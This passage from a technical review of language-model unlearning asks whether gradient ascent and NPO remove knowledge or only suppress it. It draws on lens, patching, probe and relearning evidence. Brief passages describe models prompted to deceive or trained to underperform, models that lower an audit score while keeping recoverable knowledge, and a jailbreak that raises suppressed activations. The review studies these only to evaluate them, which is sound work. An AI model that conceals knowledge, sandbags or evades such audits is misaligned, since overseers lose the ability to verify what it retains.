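| 29 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 31 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 32 | −1 | 5 | 1 | 0.002 |

The target is clearly the most probable token up to layer 29, then loses almost all its probability in the last three layers. The late-layer claim predicts this pattern, but something other than unlearning could also cause it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the lens to find where language models suppress the correct answer in character-counting tasks, which don't involve unlearning. A late fall is therefore evidence about GA or NPO only if the original model doesn't show it on the same text.

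After unlearning, the logit lens can use either the original or the updated unembedding matrix, and the choice can reverse the result. Suppose the original model has the lens logits listed for layer 29, and GA changes only the unembedding row for "Historical", which lowers that token's logit at layer 29 by 7. The target's logit there is then −1 and its probability 0.035 with the altered row, but they are still 6 and 0.98 with the original row. The hidden state is identical in both cases, so the altered row hides information that every layer before it still encodes.

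Lee and colleagues, who compared 20 measures of unlearning, decode every model's hidden states with the original model's head (its final norm and unembedding), so changes to the head don't affect the reading. This doesn't show what the unlearned model would output, so it is useful to decode the last layer with the unlearned model's own head as well. The difference between the two readings is the effect of the changed head. In LoRA runs that freeze the norm and unembedding, the two heads are identical, so the readings are too.

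A theorem by Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, describes the extreme case, in which the head ignores a whole direction of the hidden state. For a unit vector $v$, they define

$$\Delta(v) = \min_{\lambda} \max_w |u_w \cdot v - \lambda|$$

If $\Delta(v)$ is 0, moving the hidden state along $v$ adds the same amount to every logit, and the softmax cancels it. Under the paper's assumptions, the information about the answer that reaches the output is at most $\Delta(v)^2$ times the variance of the signal along $v$. The information in the hidden state has a lower bound that doesn't depend on the unembedding, so the hidden state can retain information about the answer even when none of it reaches the output.

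The theorem proves that such a model can exist, not that GA or NPO produces one. An ordinary unembedding with 32,000 rows of 4,096 entries is unlikely to have a direction that it maps to zero, so unlearning would have to create one. A small change would be enough. If the rows have no preferred direction, deleting one direction from all of them changes the matrix by about 1.6% and leaves its cosine similarity with the original at 0.9999, so the 0.999 test of Hong and colleagues would not detect it. The lower bound is also limited because it uses entropy power, which is zero for a variable with finitely many values. For a fixed set of possible genres, the bound guarantees only that the information isn't negative.

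The lens can also be wrong even when it uses the original head. It assumes that intermediate states use the same format as final ones, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls its critical limitation. It is also correlational, so it can't show that the model uses the information it reads. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token. A low lens reading in the middle layers is therefore weak evidence that unlearning removed the information.

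### Where the original model forms an answer

Kim and colleagues tested whether another model could use an intermediate state, using the original and retrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B for TOFU's 5% task. For each token of a forget-set answer, they did the following:

1. Run both models on the question and the answer so far.
2. At one layer, replace the retrained model's hidden state at the current position with the original model's.
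3. Let the remaining layers of the retrained model finish the prediction.

Grafting a single vector from the original model into the retrained model raised the retrained model's accuracy from 0.61 to 1.00. The states at all earlier positions still came from the retrained model, so its later attention layers could not have retrieved the missing fact from them. The grafted vector must have carried the fact, and layers that had never trained on it could turn it into the right token.

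A graft at the last layer succeeds almost automatically, because only the final norm and unembedding remain. The more informative result is how early the graft begins to work. Kim and colleagues define the formation–readout boundary of a token $t$ in context $x$ as the first layer from which the graft succeeds at every later layer too:

$$\ell^*(x) = \min\big\{\ell : \tilde{M}_{k+1:L}(h_k(x)) \text{ ranks } t \text{ first for all } k \ge \ell\big\}$$

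Here $h_k(x)$ is the original model's state after layer $k$, and $\tilde{M}_{k+1:L}$ is the retrained model's layers $k+1$ through $L$ with its final norm and unembedding. Among the 39% of tokens that the retrained model could not predict by itself, the boundary varied widely across inputs.

The effect of a late-layer change on a fact depends on where the original model forms the answer. If the answer has formed by layer 18, a change confined to layers 28 to 32 leaves it in place and only blocks its readout. If the answer isn't complete until layer 30, the same change may stop it from forming. The same weight change could therefore suppress one fact and partly remove another, so no single layer separates suppression from removal for a whole forget set.

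The grafted states all came from the original model, so the experiment doesn't show what GA or NPO leaves behind. Grafting an unlearned model's states into the same retrained model would be a direct test. If the retrained model then produced the forgotten answers, that would show that the unlearned model's states still encode them in a form that a model without the knowledge can use.

Finding the boundary exactly requires a retrained model, so Kim and colleagues use the logit lens to estimate it as the first layer from which the target remains the top prediction. They build an unlearning loss on this estimate. They also compared the logit lens with the tuned lens, which learns to map each layer's states to final-layer states, and the Jacobian lens, which applies a linear estimate of what the later layers do. The logit lens was the best at distinguishing states past the boundary from those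 before it. Kim and colleagues suspect that the other two lenses detect the target before the model has finished forming it. If so, those lenses could overstate how much an early state contains.

### The Unlearning Depth Score

Lee and colleagues apply a related transplant to unlearned models in the opposite direction. They insert other models' hidden states into the original model and measure how much worse it predicts the answer. Their Unlearning Depth Score (UDS) uses only the part of each answer that states the fact, such as "Historical Fiction", and not the template wording. They give the original model the question and the correct answer, and record the log-probability $s_{i,t}$ it assigns to each token $t$ of the fact in example $i$.

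In the first stage, they replace the original model's residual stream at layer $\ell$ with the retrained model's, at the positions that predict the fact. The average drop in log-probability over its $T_i$ tokens is

$$\Delta^{\mathrm{ret}}_{i,\ell} = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\big(s_{i,t} - s^{\mathrm{ret}}_{i,\ell,t}\big)$$

where $s^{\mathrm{ret}}_{i,\ell,t}$ is the log-probability after the replacement. A large drop means that the original model's state at this layer held something that the retrained model's lacks. Only layers with a drop above 0.05 count, which on average leaves about 11 of the 16 layers in Llama-3.2-1B.

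In the second stage, the replacement states come from the unlearned model, giving a drop $\Delta^{\mathrm{unl}}_{i,\ell}$. Each layer's erasure ratio compares the two drops, and the score for an example is a weighted average of the ratios over the layers that count:

$$r_{i,\ell} = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\Delta^{\mathrm{unl}}_{i,\ell}}{\Delta^{\mathrm{ret}}_{i,\ell}},\,0,\,1\right), \qquad \mathrm{UDS}_i = \frac{\sum_\ell \Delta^{\mathrm{ret}}_{i,\ell}\, r_{i,\ell}}{\sum_\ell \Delta^{\mathrm{ret}}_{i,\ell}}$$

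The clip function limits each ratio to between 0 and 1. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, because the original model does as well with the unlearned model's states as with its own. A score of 1 means it does no better with them than with the retrained model's states. The unlearned model's score is the average over examples.

Lee and colleagues first checked the scale on models that had never seen part of the forget set. In Llama-3.2-1B, a model that had missed 10% of it scored 0.153, and one that had missed half scored 0.496. UDS then scored 0.971 at separating the 60 models on which CKA had scored only 0.648, and it beat all 19 other measures. A threshold of 0.77 best separated models that had trained on the forget set from those that had not. The logit lens, read through the original head, scored 0.927, so it is still useful on average despite its errors in individual cases.

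The main test covered 150 versions of Llama-3.2-1B, unlearned with eight methods on TOFU's 10% task. For each method, Lee and colleagues selected the configuration with the best balance of forgetting, privacy and utility. The selected GradDiff model scored 0.515, NPO 0.619 and SimNPO 0.739, all below the cut-off of 0.77. NPO used a retain term and $\beta = 0.1$. None of the eight methods was gradient ascent without a retain term.

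These scores fall between what the simplest form of suppression and full removal would produce. If NPO had changed only the unembedding, its hidden states would be identical to the original model's and its score would be 0. Full removal would give a score near 1. Raising NPO's learning rate from $2 \times 10^{-5}$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$ increased its score by 0.199, to about 0.82, which is above the cut-off and above the selected SimNPO model's score. The learning rate thus affected the score more than the choice between NPO and SimNPO did. Xu and colleagues likewise found that higher learning rates did more lasting damage to what a model had learned.

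UNDIAL had the highest score, 0.871. It trains the model to reproduce its own predictions with the forget-set tokens' logits lowered. Its forget loss, like those of GA and NPO, depends on the network only through its output probabilities. A loss defined on the output can therefore change intermediate states a great deal.

An intermediate average could still result from a mostly late change, because the weights $\Delta^{\mathrm{ret}}$ tend to grow with depth. Lee and colleagues give the weights for every second layer in one example, and these rise from 0.05 at layer 7 to 1.71 at layer 15, the last layer (counting from 0). If the missing weights are interpolated, complete erasure in the last three of the 16 layers and none before would give a score of about 0.59, close to NPO's 0.619. If other examples have similar weights, NPO's score rules out a change confined to the unembedding or the very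 last layer, but not one confined to the last quarter of the network. The erasure ratios for each layer would distinguish such a late change from moderate erasure throughout.

The average also combines scores for different kinds of answers. Lee and colleagues examined a model trained to reply "I don't know" to forget-set questions. It scored 0.624 on yes-or-no questions and at most 0.05 on all other types. Answers from the NPO model also vary, judging by a few samples Kim and colleagues printed. The model gave one invented author's correct name with the space missing, "HinaAmeen", and for another author it gave the same wrong name as the retrained model. An average of 0.6 may therefore come from a model that has lost some facts completely and kept others, so the spread of scores across examples matters as much as the mean.

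### When the lens and patching disagree

The example with published layer values tests the fact "historical fiction" in a model unlearned with IdkDPO, which uses DPO to favour "I don't know" over the forget-set answer. The lens gave an overall erasure score of 0.801, above the 0.77 threshold, while patching gave 0.209, far below it. The table shows how much the answer's log-probability fell relative to the original model, first when the lens decodes the state directly and then when the original model's later layers process it.

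| Layer | Lens: unlearned | Lens: retrained | Lens: share erased | Patching: unlearned | Patching: retrained | Patching: share erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 100% | −0.06 | 0.05 | 0% |
| 9 | 1.38 | 1.38 | 100% | 0.04 | 0.35 | 11% |
| 11 | 2.06 | 1.25 | 100% | 0.09 | 0.84 | 11% |
| 13 | 2.47 | 0.93 | 100% | 0.30 | 1.30 | 23% |
| 15 | 0.44 | 1.71 | 25% | 0.44 | 1.71 | 25% |

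At layer 13, the answer was less readable through the lens in the unlearned model than in a model that had never learned it. Simply removing the answer would not make it less readable than that. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that unlearning rotated or distorted the representations so that the fixed unembedding no longer matched them, although the original model's later layers could still process them.

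For example, suppose a hidden state has two relevant coordinates. The unembedding uses the first directly, and a later MLP adds five times the second to the target's logit.

| Model | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Lens logit | Logit after later layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Unlearned | −1 | 2 | −1 | 9 |
| Retrained | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lens logit falls by 2 after unlearning, more than the gap of 1 between the original and retrained models, so the lens indicates complete erasure. After the later layers, however, the unlearned model has lost only 2 of the 11 points that separate the original from the retrained model, so patching gives a score of 0.18. A general shift of the hidden states, like the one Chen and colleagues found in the final layer after NPO, could make the lens overstate erasure in this way if it also occurred in earlier layers.

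At the last layer, both methods give 25% because no later layers remain and patching becomes identical to the lens. The example demonstrates an error of the lens, but not late suppression, because the model's output had barely lost the answer. The drop of 0.436 in log-probability left each answer token with about 65% of its original probability, compared with 18% for the retrained model. The test also supplies the opening of the correct answer, so it may not detect refusals in a model that has mainly learned to begin with "I don't know".

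### What patching can get wrong

Kim and colleagues object to patching into a model that already knows the fact, because its later layers may complete the answer by themselves. UDS is open to this objection because it replaces states only where the model predicts the fact. The original model's states remain at earlier positions, including those for the author's name, so later attention layers can retrieve the answer from them. UDS's first stage corrects for much of this by counting a layer only if the retrained model's states cause a noticeable drop there.

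The correction can still fail because the retrained model's state contains some information. For example, when asked about a forgotten author from Tokyo, Kim and colleagues' retrained model answered with a different Japanese name. Suppose the original model's later layers add 3 to the correct token's logit whatever state they receive, and there is only one rival token. The table compares three states, taking the original model's probability for the answer as 1.

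| State inserted | Logit of answer | Logit of rival | Probability of answer | Erasure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained, favours the rival | 3 | 5 | 0.12 | 1 (by definition) |
| Unlearned, contains nothing about the answer | 3 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Unlearned, pushes against the answer | −2 | 0 | 0.12 | 1 |

The second state has lost the fact completely, but patching indicates that almost all of it remains. The third still singles out the correct answer by suppressing it, but patching indicates complete erasure. GA could produce this third state because it keeps lowering an answer's logit long after the answer has become improbable. UDS therefore measures how far a state still supports the original answer, not how much information the state contains about it. Because the score is clipped, a state far worse than the retrained model's also scores 1, so Lee and colleagues recommend checking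 utility alongside the score.

Lee and colleagues set the 0.77 cut-off using models that had either learned the forget set through ordinary training or never seen it. Neither group had been trained to suppress anything, so it is a further assumption that the same cut-off separates suppression from removal in unlearned models.

### Evidence for removal under NPO

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, audited 398 public models unlearned on TOFU's 10% task. They chose the Jacobian lens because unlearning may shift hidden states and make direct decoding unreliable. The lens first multiplies a state by an average of how later states respond to changes in it, and then applies the usual norm and unembedding:

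$$z^{(\ell)} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell), \qquad J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, $T$ is a later layer, and the average is over ordinary text and over pairs of positions. For each question that refers to a forgotten author without naming them, the audit checks whether any piece of the author's name appears among the ten highest-ranked tokens in a band of middle and late layers. It skips questions where the model outputs the name. The results are scaled so that the original model scores 1 and the retrained model scores 0, the reverse of UDS.

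| Method | Median score | Models above the retrained level | Significantly above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.62 | 85% | 68% |
| SimNPO | 0.62 | 98% | 88% |
| NPO | 0.00 | 46% | 26% |

After unlearning with GradDiff or SimNPO, the names usually remained more accessible than in a model that had never learned them, but this was not true of the typical NPO model. The NPO result is evidence against the general claim that unlearning leaves knowledge in place. It also conflicts with the ranking under UDS, where the selected SimNPO model showed more erasure than the selected NPO model. However, Song and colleagues tested for the author's name and report medians over all configurations, while Lee and colleagues tested for the answer and compared one chosen configuration per method. A low median also need not mean selective removal, because a badly damaged model may show few names too.

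*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) agrees with Song and colleagues about NPO. Its internal readout is designed to detect answers that a model has learned but conceals, and it still works when the model is prompted to deceive or trained to underperform on purpose. After NPO and RMU, however, the readout's scores fall to the level of its scores on items the model never learned. The paper classes both methods as erasure because no prompt brings the answers back, but it accepts that light fine-tuning can restore some of them, so "erasure" in this sense is a weaker condition than removal.

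A low score may also mean that the model now encodes the answer in a way the readout can't detect. When Song and colleagues trained models to minimise the score they had developed, the score fell, but the models recovered more of the forgotten material under later retraining. This objection is weaker for the NPO result because NPO doesn't train against any such readout.

### What trained probes recover

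A probe is a small model trained to predict some piece of information from a frozen language model's hidden states. It doesn't depend on the unembedding or the later layers, so it can find information in a format that they can't decode. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, give the clearest result for GA. They trained linear probes on each layer of Qwen3-8B to pick the correct answer to four-choice questions from the biology part of WMDP, a benchmark on hazardous knowledge. In the original model, probe accuracy rose with depth to a plateau above 76% in the late layers. After GA, it was still about 67–68%, compared with 25% for chance.

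The model's own accuracy fell much further, from 64.8% to 38.9%. GA removed about 65% of the model's above-chance accuracy but only about 17% of the probe's. The hidden states therefore still contained much of the information that distinguishes the right answer, in a form that a linear classifier could use. Das and Roy did not test NPO.

They conclude that GA mainly disrupts the "late-stage projection heads", but the probes don't show where the disruption happens. A method that acts directly on internal representations left the same 67–68% decodable, so high decodability isn't specific to changes at the output. The drop of 8 or 9 points also means that GA moderately altered what the probes could read.

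The size of the remainder is uncertain too. The probe on the original model outscored the model itself by at least 11 points. It may have found knowledge that the model has but fails to use. It may equally have learned regularities in the questions, such as the way their writers phrase correct options. In that case, 25% would be the wrong baseline, because a probe might score well above chance even on a model that had never learned the biology. Probe accuracy dropped to about 31.5% after the authors' own method, LOCUS, which deletes selected directions from the inputs to certain layers. This is evidence against the purely superficial explanation, but those directions could carry the regularities as well as the knowledge.

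Reisizadeh and colleagues used a more powerful probe that generates text. For each layer, they copied the unlearned model's unembedding, trained the copy on 80% of the forget set to produce the answers from that layer's hidden states, and tested it on the remaining 20%. In most cases, the probes recovered more than appeared in the models' own output. On a collection of news articles, NPO had reduced Llama-2-7B's text-overlap score for verbatim reproduction from 56.3 to 0.3, but probes on several layers still recovered significant amounts. For one question, the NPO model answered 2004, but a probe on layer 28 gave the correct answer, 2005.

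Unlearning did not always remove much of the knowledge from the model's output. On the knowledge questions about the same articles, NPO's score fell only from 63.7 to 41.3. On TOFU, the share of generated answers that implied the correct one fell from 26.7% to 18.6%. A probe that finds the answers in such a model is partly detecting knowledge that still appears in the model's output.

These probes can also learn the answers from their own training data. For Llama-2-7B, each probe has about 131 million weights, and the news questions supply only 80 training pairs. On TOFU, a random split would put most of each author's 20 questions in the training set. If the hidden state identifies the author, the probe can learn which words tend to appear in that author's answers and reuse them on the held-out questions, even if the language model has lost every fact. Reisizadeh and colleagues compare their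 probes with the original model and with each unlearned model's output, but neither comparison measures this effect.

Weak probes can miss information that a model still encodes. RMU looks successful under linear probes on WMDP, but Reisizadeh and colleagues extracted more hazardous content from it with generated answers. A strong probe can supply the information itself, so no single level of probe strength is correct.

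A probe can also detect a signal that is too small to matter. If two possible answers differ by 0.01 along some direction and the noise is 0.001, a linear probe can separate them almost perfectly by giving that direction a large weight, but the difference may have no effect on the model's later layers. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows part of this in small artificial networks, where training the other outputs was enough to weaken a target output while stronger probes still found traces of it. The paper doesn't claim that language models behave the same way. It recommends measuring a signal's size separately from how well it separates cases.

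With TOFU, unlike WMDP, researchers could train the same probe on the retrained model's hidden states, using the same questions, as a control. The probe's accuracy there would come from its own learning and from guessing, so only accuracy above that level on a GA or NPO model would indicate information that unlearning had failed to remove. Splitting the data by author instead of by question would make the test stricter, because the probe could not learn about an author from the training questions and use that to answer the test questions.

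## Whether late changes amount to suppression

The late-layer claim usually comes with an argument in four steps:

1. GA and NPO act mainly at the output end of the network.
2. The output end reads information out and doesn't store it.
3. The earlier layers still encode the forget-set information.
4. So the unlearned model suppresses certain tokens and keeps the knowledge.

The conclusion follows from the third step, that the earlier encoding is intact, and the observation that the model has stopped giving the answer. The first two steps make the third likely, because if unlearning changes only the part of the network that reads information out, the encoding before that part should survive. If either of the first two steps fails, the earlier encoding may still be intact, but showing this requires separate evidence.

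### The output end

*Position* puts GA and NPO in a category called "output likelihood suppression", for methods that explicitly change the probability of selected outputs. The label fits the losses, which act on output probabilities by definition, but it does not imply that the methods change the output layers. That is an empirical claim, and the large early-layer gradients in Llama-2-7B are evidence against it.

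A defender can reply that the change reaches the output through the last few MLPs, wherever it began, because restoring their coefficients brings back most of the original output. But this premise is weaker than the original one and no longer supports the third step, since the late coefficients would also change if an early layer had stopped producing the information altogether.

The best evidence that the layers near the output only read information out comes from a grafting experiment by Kim and colleagues. They passed the original model's hidden states to layers that had never been trained on the forget set, and those layers produced the right answers. But the layer from which the graft works varies widely between tokens, so for some tokens fairly late layers may still be forming the answer. Late MLPs can also hold content of their own. In Llama-2-7B-chat, researchers have found value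 vectors tied to single concepts as deep as layer 27 of 32.

One could instead define the output end separately for each token, as the layers after its answer has formed. The second premise then holds almost by definition, but the first becomes much harder to establish, because it requires showing that GA and NPO act mainly after each token's own boundary. Profiles averaged over a whole forget set can't show that.

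### Early changes that suppress, late changes that remove

The objection to the third premise is that "intact" overstates the evidence, because the depth scores for GradDiff and NPO lie between those of an untouched model and a retrained one. The argument still holds if suppression can be partial, with some facts lost and others retained but not expressed. It then supports only the weaker conclusion that the model keeps part of the knowledge.

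Regardless of what survives in the earlier layers, the location of the weight changes doesn't determine whether they amount to suppression. In the toy network described above, an early layer writes a signal of 2 for a fact, and a late MLP with a key of 1 and a value of 5 turns it into a logit of 10. If the late key also has a weight of −2 on a second coordinate that is normally 0, unlearning could train the early layer to write a 1 there whenever the prompt concerns a forgotten author. The late coefficient would then become $2 \times 1 + 1 \times (-2) = 0$.

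| What unlearning changed | Fact signal | Second coordinate | Logit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0 | 10 | model answers |
| Early weights write to the second coordinate | 2 | 1 | 0 | suppression |
| Early weights stop writing the fact | 0 | 0 | 0 | removal |
| Late key falls to 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | suppression |

In the second row, every changed weight is in an early layer, yet the fact still reaches the late MLP at full strength. The third premise can therefore hold when the first is false, and early changes don't prove that the fact was removed. Late changes don't prove suppression, because they can also remove a fact. For example, if a late value vector is the only link between an author and a genre, erasing that vector removes the link.

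Late layers can certainly suppress facts in a real model. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) trained only the first half of a model's layers on random birth years for invented people, until it answered 98% of the questions. They then froze that half and ran GradDiff on the second half to unlearn some of the birth years. Accuracy fell to 35% on those birth years, while accuracy on other people's was 82%. The weights that had learned the birth years were unchanged, so the late layers must have been suppressing them for specific people. The experiment restricted the changes to the late layers, so it doesn't show that GradDiff would concentrate them there without that restriction.

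### What counts as removal

Deeb and Roger also give a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, treated as random, and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the information if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Had the answer been different, the unlearned weights would look no different, apart from the randomness of training. The definition covers only answers that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

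It also rules out training a model to consistently avoid the right answer. Their example is the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. A model that always picks the wrong year scores 0%, but its choice reveals the right year, which is one full bit of information, while a model that picks at random reveals nothing. GA has no stopping point, so it can push a model past random guessing until it consistently avoids the right answer, which it can only do if it still encodes that answer.

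*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) counts refusal and high uncertainty as true unlearning, and wrong answers as obfuscation. On TOFU, even the retrained model would fail that standard, because it often invents plausible answers to questions about the forgotten authors. Refusal may be better behaviour for a product, but it is a poor test of whether the model has lost the information.

#### A single changed row

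If unlearning changes only the unembedding row for "Historical" in a model with separate input and output embeddings, the result is pure suppression, because everything before that row still encodes the genre. The altered row is also a clue to the answer. The change is crude, since it makes the model less able to write "Historical" about anyone.

Output tests can miss even a change made only to the logits. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught invented facts to nine small open models. They then subtracted 10 from the logits of the answers to be forgotten, which divides the odds of those answers by about 22,000 but changes nothing inside the network. The altered model still passed all their tests based on ordinary forward passes in 12 of 45 combinations of model and random seed.

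#### "HinaAmeen"

Kim and colleagues prompted their unlearned Llama-3.1-8B models for the full name of a geology author born in Karachi. The answer to be forgotten was "Hina Ameen". The retrained model output "Anaya Jehangir", the NPO model "HinaAmeen", and the GradDiff model "Hinaameer Ameen".

An exact string match would count the NPO answer as forgotten, though any reader can recover the name from it. Kim and colleagues explain that these methods lower the probability of only the original answer's tokens, so a reply that begins with a different token can still reveal the name. Llama's vocabulary has separate tokens for a word piece with and without a leading space, so NPO may have lowered the probability of one but not the other. Suppression failed here, and the answer is good evidence that the model still encoded the name. The answer is weak evidence about which layers changed, because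 a changed unembedding row or a change in an earlier layer could have made the usual token less likely.

The missing space proves nothing by itself. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) prints a SimNPO answer with the same quirk to a question about the professions of Hina Ameen's parents. In the answer, "HinaAmeen'S" father is a doctor and her mother a locksmith, but the father was actually an estate agent and the mother a doctor. The question supplied the name, and "doctor" could be a remnant of the fact or simply a common guess.

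Yang and Yeung have broader evidence that these losses are tied to particular wordings. They tested each unlearned model, none larger than 1.7 billion parameters, on paraphrases that appeared in neither the original training nor the unlearning. Among the models produced by GA, NPO and a third loss-based method, between 77% and 87% failed a statistical test for remaining knowledge. The third method trains the model back towards its earlier predictions and had the same weakness, so the weakness isn't limited to losses that push probabilities down.

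#### Image classifiers with intact features

The clearest cases of late suppression come from image classifiers. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, made classifiers forget whole classes, such as all aeroplanes. A classifier's last layer has one weight row per class, and in a well-trained network that row points in the same direction as the class's average feature vector $\mu_k$. Gao and colleagues proved that if the features stay fixed, the best solution for a gradient-ascent loss turns the forgotten class's row around:

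$$w_k = -(1-\gamma)\,\mu_k, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

The features still identify the class, but the last layer now scores it as low as possible. The proof assumes intact features, so it can't show that unlearning leaves them intact. The experiments are more informative. After several methods updated the whole network, the forgotten class's row of last-layer weights no longer aligned with its features, while the rows for retained classes mostly still did. Training only the last layer also worked. On CIFAR-10 with one forgotten class, NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent with training on retained data, reached 0% accuracy on that class and about 93% on the others, whether it updated the whole network or only the last layer.

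Gao and colleagues froze the features and trained a new last layer on all classes to see what the features still encoded. The table shows this probe's accuracy on the forgotten classes, where the retrained and unlearned models themselves scored below 1%.

| Data and number of forgotten classes | Original | Retrained | NegGrad+ | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 94.0% | 77.4% | 67.1% | 92.5% |
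| CIFAR-10, 3 | 94.0% | 67.3% | 73.9% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 1 | 75.0% | 85.2% | 67.2% | 79.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 | 75.9% | 60.9% | 62.3% | 72.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1 | 60.8% | 46.4% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 | 66.1% | 30.4% | 54.7% | 57.8% |

A network retrained without aeroplanes still has features that separate them from other things, because features learned from other classes transfer. Compared with the retrained column, NegGrad+ left less information in two of the six settings and only slightly more in another. It left clearly more on Tiny-ImageNet, as random labels did in almost every setting. "Intact features" therefore describes NegGrad+, the gradient-ascent method, less well than it describes random labels.

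Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, had the same problem with a vision transformer. They took features specific to the forgotten class from the original model, inserted them into the unlearned model at ten times the difference between the two models, and counted recovered predictions as a sign of suppression. A gradient-ascent method recovered to 100% on CIFAR-10, but a model retrained from the pretrained checkpoint without the class also recovered, to between 96% and 100%. They conclude that features from pretraining survive retraining. They may, but the test supplies the features itself, so recovery mainly shows that the later layers still respond to them.

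The comparison with language models is also limited because each class in a classifier has its own output row, which can be reversed without harming anything else, while a language model uses the same row for every occurrence of a word such as "historical". This favours putting some of the change from GA in earlier layers, where it can be specific to one author, at least when a retain term penalises damage elsewhere.

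### Concept vectors in the MLP weights

Hidden states show what a model encodes while it processes a particular prompt. Hong, Yu and colleagues looked for knowledge in the weights instead, in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2024; published in 2025 as *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*). They searched the middle and upper MLPs of Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B for value vectors that each promote tokens related to a single concept. For example, one vector in layer 20 of Llama promotes "Harry", "Hog", "Row", "Herm" and "wand".

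GPT-4 scored the candidates, and the researchers checked the best ones by hand. They kept the 285 vectors for which adding noise substantially changed the model's answers about the vector's concept but left answers about other concepts similar. They then unlearned the concepts with several methods and compared each vector before and after. The table gives the results for Llama, and its two right-hand columns show how closely the answers still match the original model's wording, where 1 is identical.

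| Method | Overlap of favoured tokens | Distance moved | Answers on the concept | Answers on other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 0.988 | 0.004 | 0.119 | 0.169 |
| GradDiff | 0.988 | 0.005 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| NPO | 0.985 | 0.006 | 0.186 | 0.262 |
| Noise added to the vector | 0.022 | 6.429 | 0.462 | 0.534 |

GA and NPO changed the answers drastically but barely moved the vectors. In the last row, noise of length 6.4 reduced the cosine similarity with the original vector to 0.179, which implies an original length of about 1.2. GA and NPO therefore moved the vectors by roughly half a percent of their length or less. Even a version of NPO restricted to training the value vectors moved them by only 0.012.

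This is strong evidence that a trace of the training data survives unlearning, because a model retrained without any text about Harry Potter would be very unlikely to have a vector favouring "Hog" and "Herm". It is less clear that the knowledge itself survives. A list of related tokens doesn't specify who Harry's best friends are, and Hong, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning may have destroyed other parameters that encode the concept.

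Their contrast with direct removal is less convincing. The noise was more than five times as long as the vector, so it would inject a large random signal whenever the vector was active. It disturbed answers about other concepts almost as much as answers about the target. They also ran gradient ascent on the same vector after adding the noise. Setting the vector to zero would have been a cleaner test.

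Hong, Yu and colleagues also measured how strongly ten of Llama's vectors activated on questions about their concepts. The average activation was 2.50 in the original model and 2.14 after GradDiff. A jailbreak prompt raised it to 3.14 in the GradDiff model, which they interpret as the jailbreak bypassing the suppression. But the same prompt raised the original model's activation to 3.58, so the gap between the two models grew from 0.36 to 0.44. The jailbreak therefore increased activation generally and did not reverse the effect of unlearning.

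### Recovery by relearning

If a little training brings an answer back, the model may have had it all along. Xu and colleagues built a classification on this idea, comparing accuracy before unlearning, after it, and after brief retraining, usually on the forget set itself.

| Regime | Retain-set accuracy after unlearning | Forget-set accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible, catastrophic | collapses | recovers |
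| Reversible, non-catastrophic | largely survives | recovers |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | collapses | stays low |
| Irreversible, non-catastrophic | largely survives | stays low |

The last regime is the goal, and they rarely saw anything like it. They worked mainly with Yi-6B on paper abstracts and code, and with Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematical reasoning. The mathematics task has no well-defined retain set, so they used general mathematics benchmarks instead, which makes it hard to separate intended forgetting from unintended damage.

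After a single unlearning request at a low learning rate, Yi-6B's representations were almost unchanged in every layer. GA with a penalty for departing from the original model lowered forget-set accuracy from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, and relearning restored it to about 77%. Xu and colleagues call this regime non-catastrophic and put the loss on the retain set at 2–5%, but they report a drop of 7 to 13 points for this method. NPO at the lowest learning rate lowered forget-set accuracy by less than 3 points, so relearning had little to restore.

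#### Small changes near the logits

Xu and colleagues support their explanation of the reversible cases, small changes near the output, with a first-order approximation. For a small change $\delta\theta$ to the weights,

$$\log p_{\theta+\delta\theta}(y \mid x) \approx \log p_\theta(y \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)^\top \delta\theta$$

They argue that a small update near the logits can dominate the last term. But that term sums over the weights of every layer, and the formula doesn't show which layer contributes most.

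Their account of irreversible damage doesn't depend on late layers either. They treat unlearning as a change $E_i$ to the weights $W_i$ of each layer of a simple feed-forward network, and expand the effect on the output:

$$\tilde{f}(x) - f(x) \approx \sum_i (W_L \cdots E_i \cdots W_1)(x) + \sum_{i<j} (W_L \cdots E_j \cdots E_i \cdots W_1)(x) + \cdots$$

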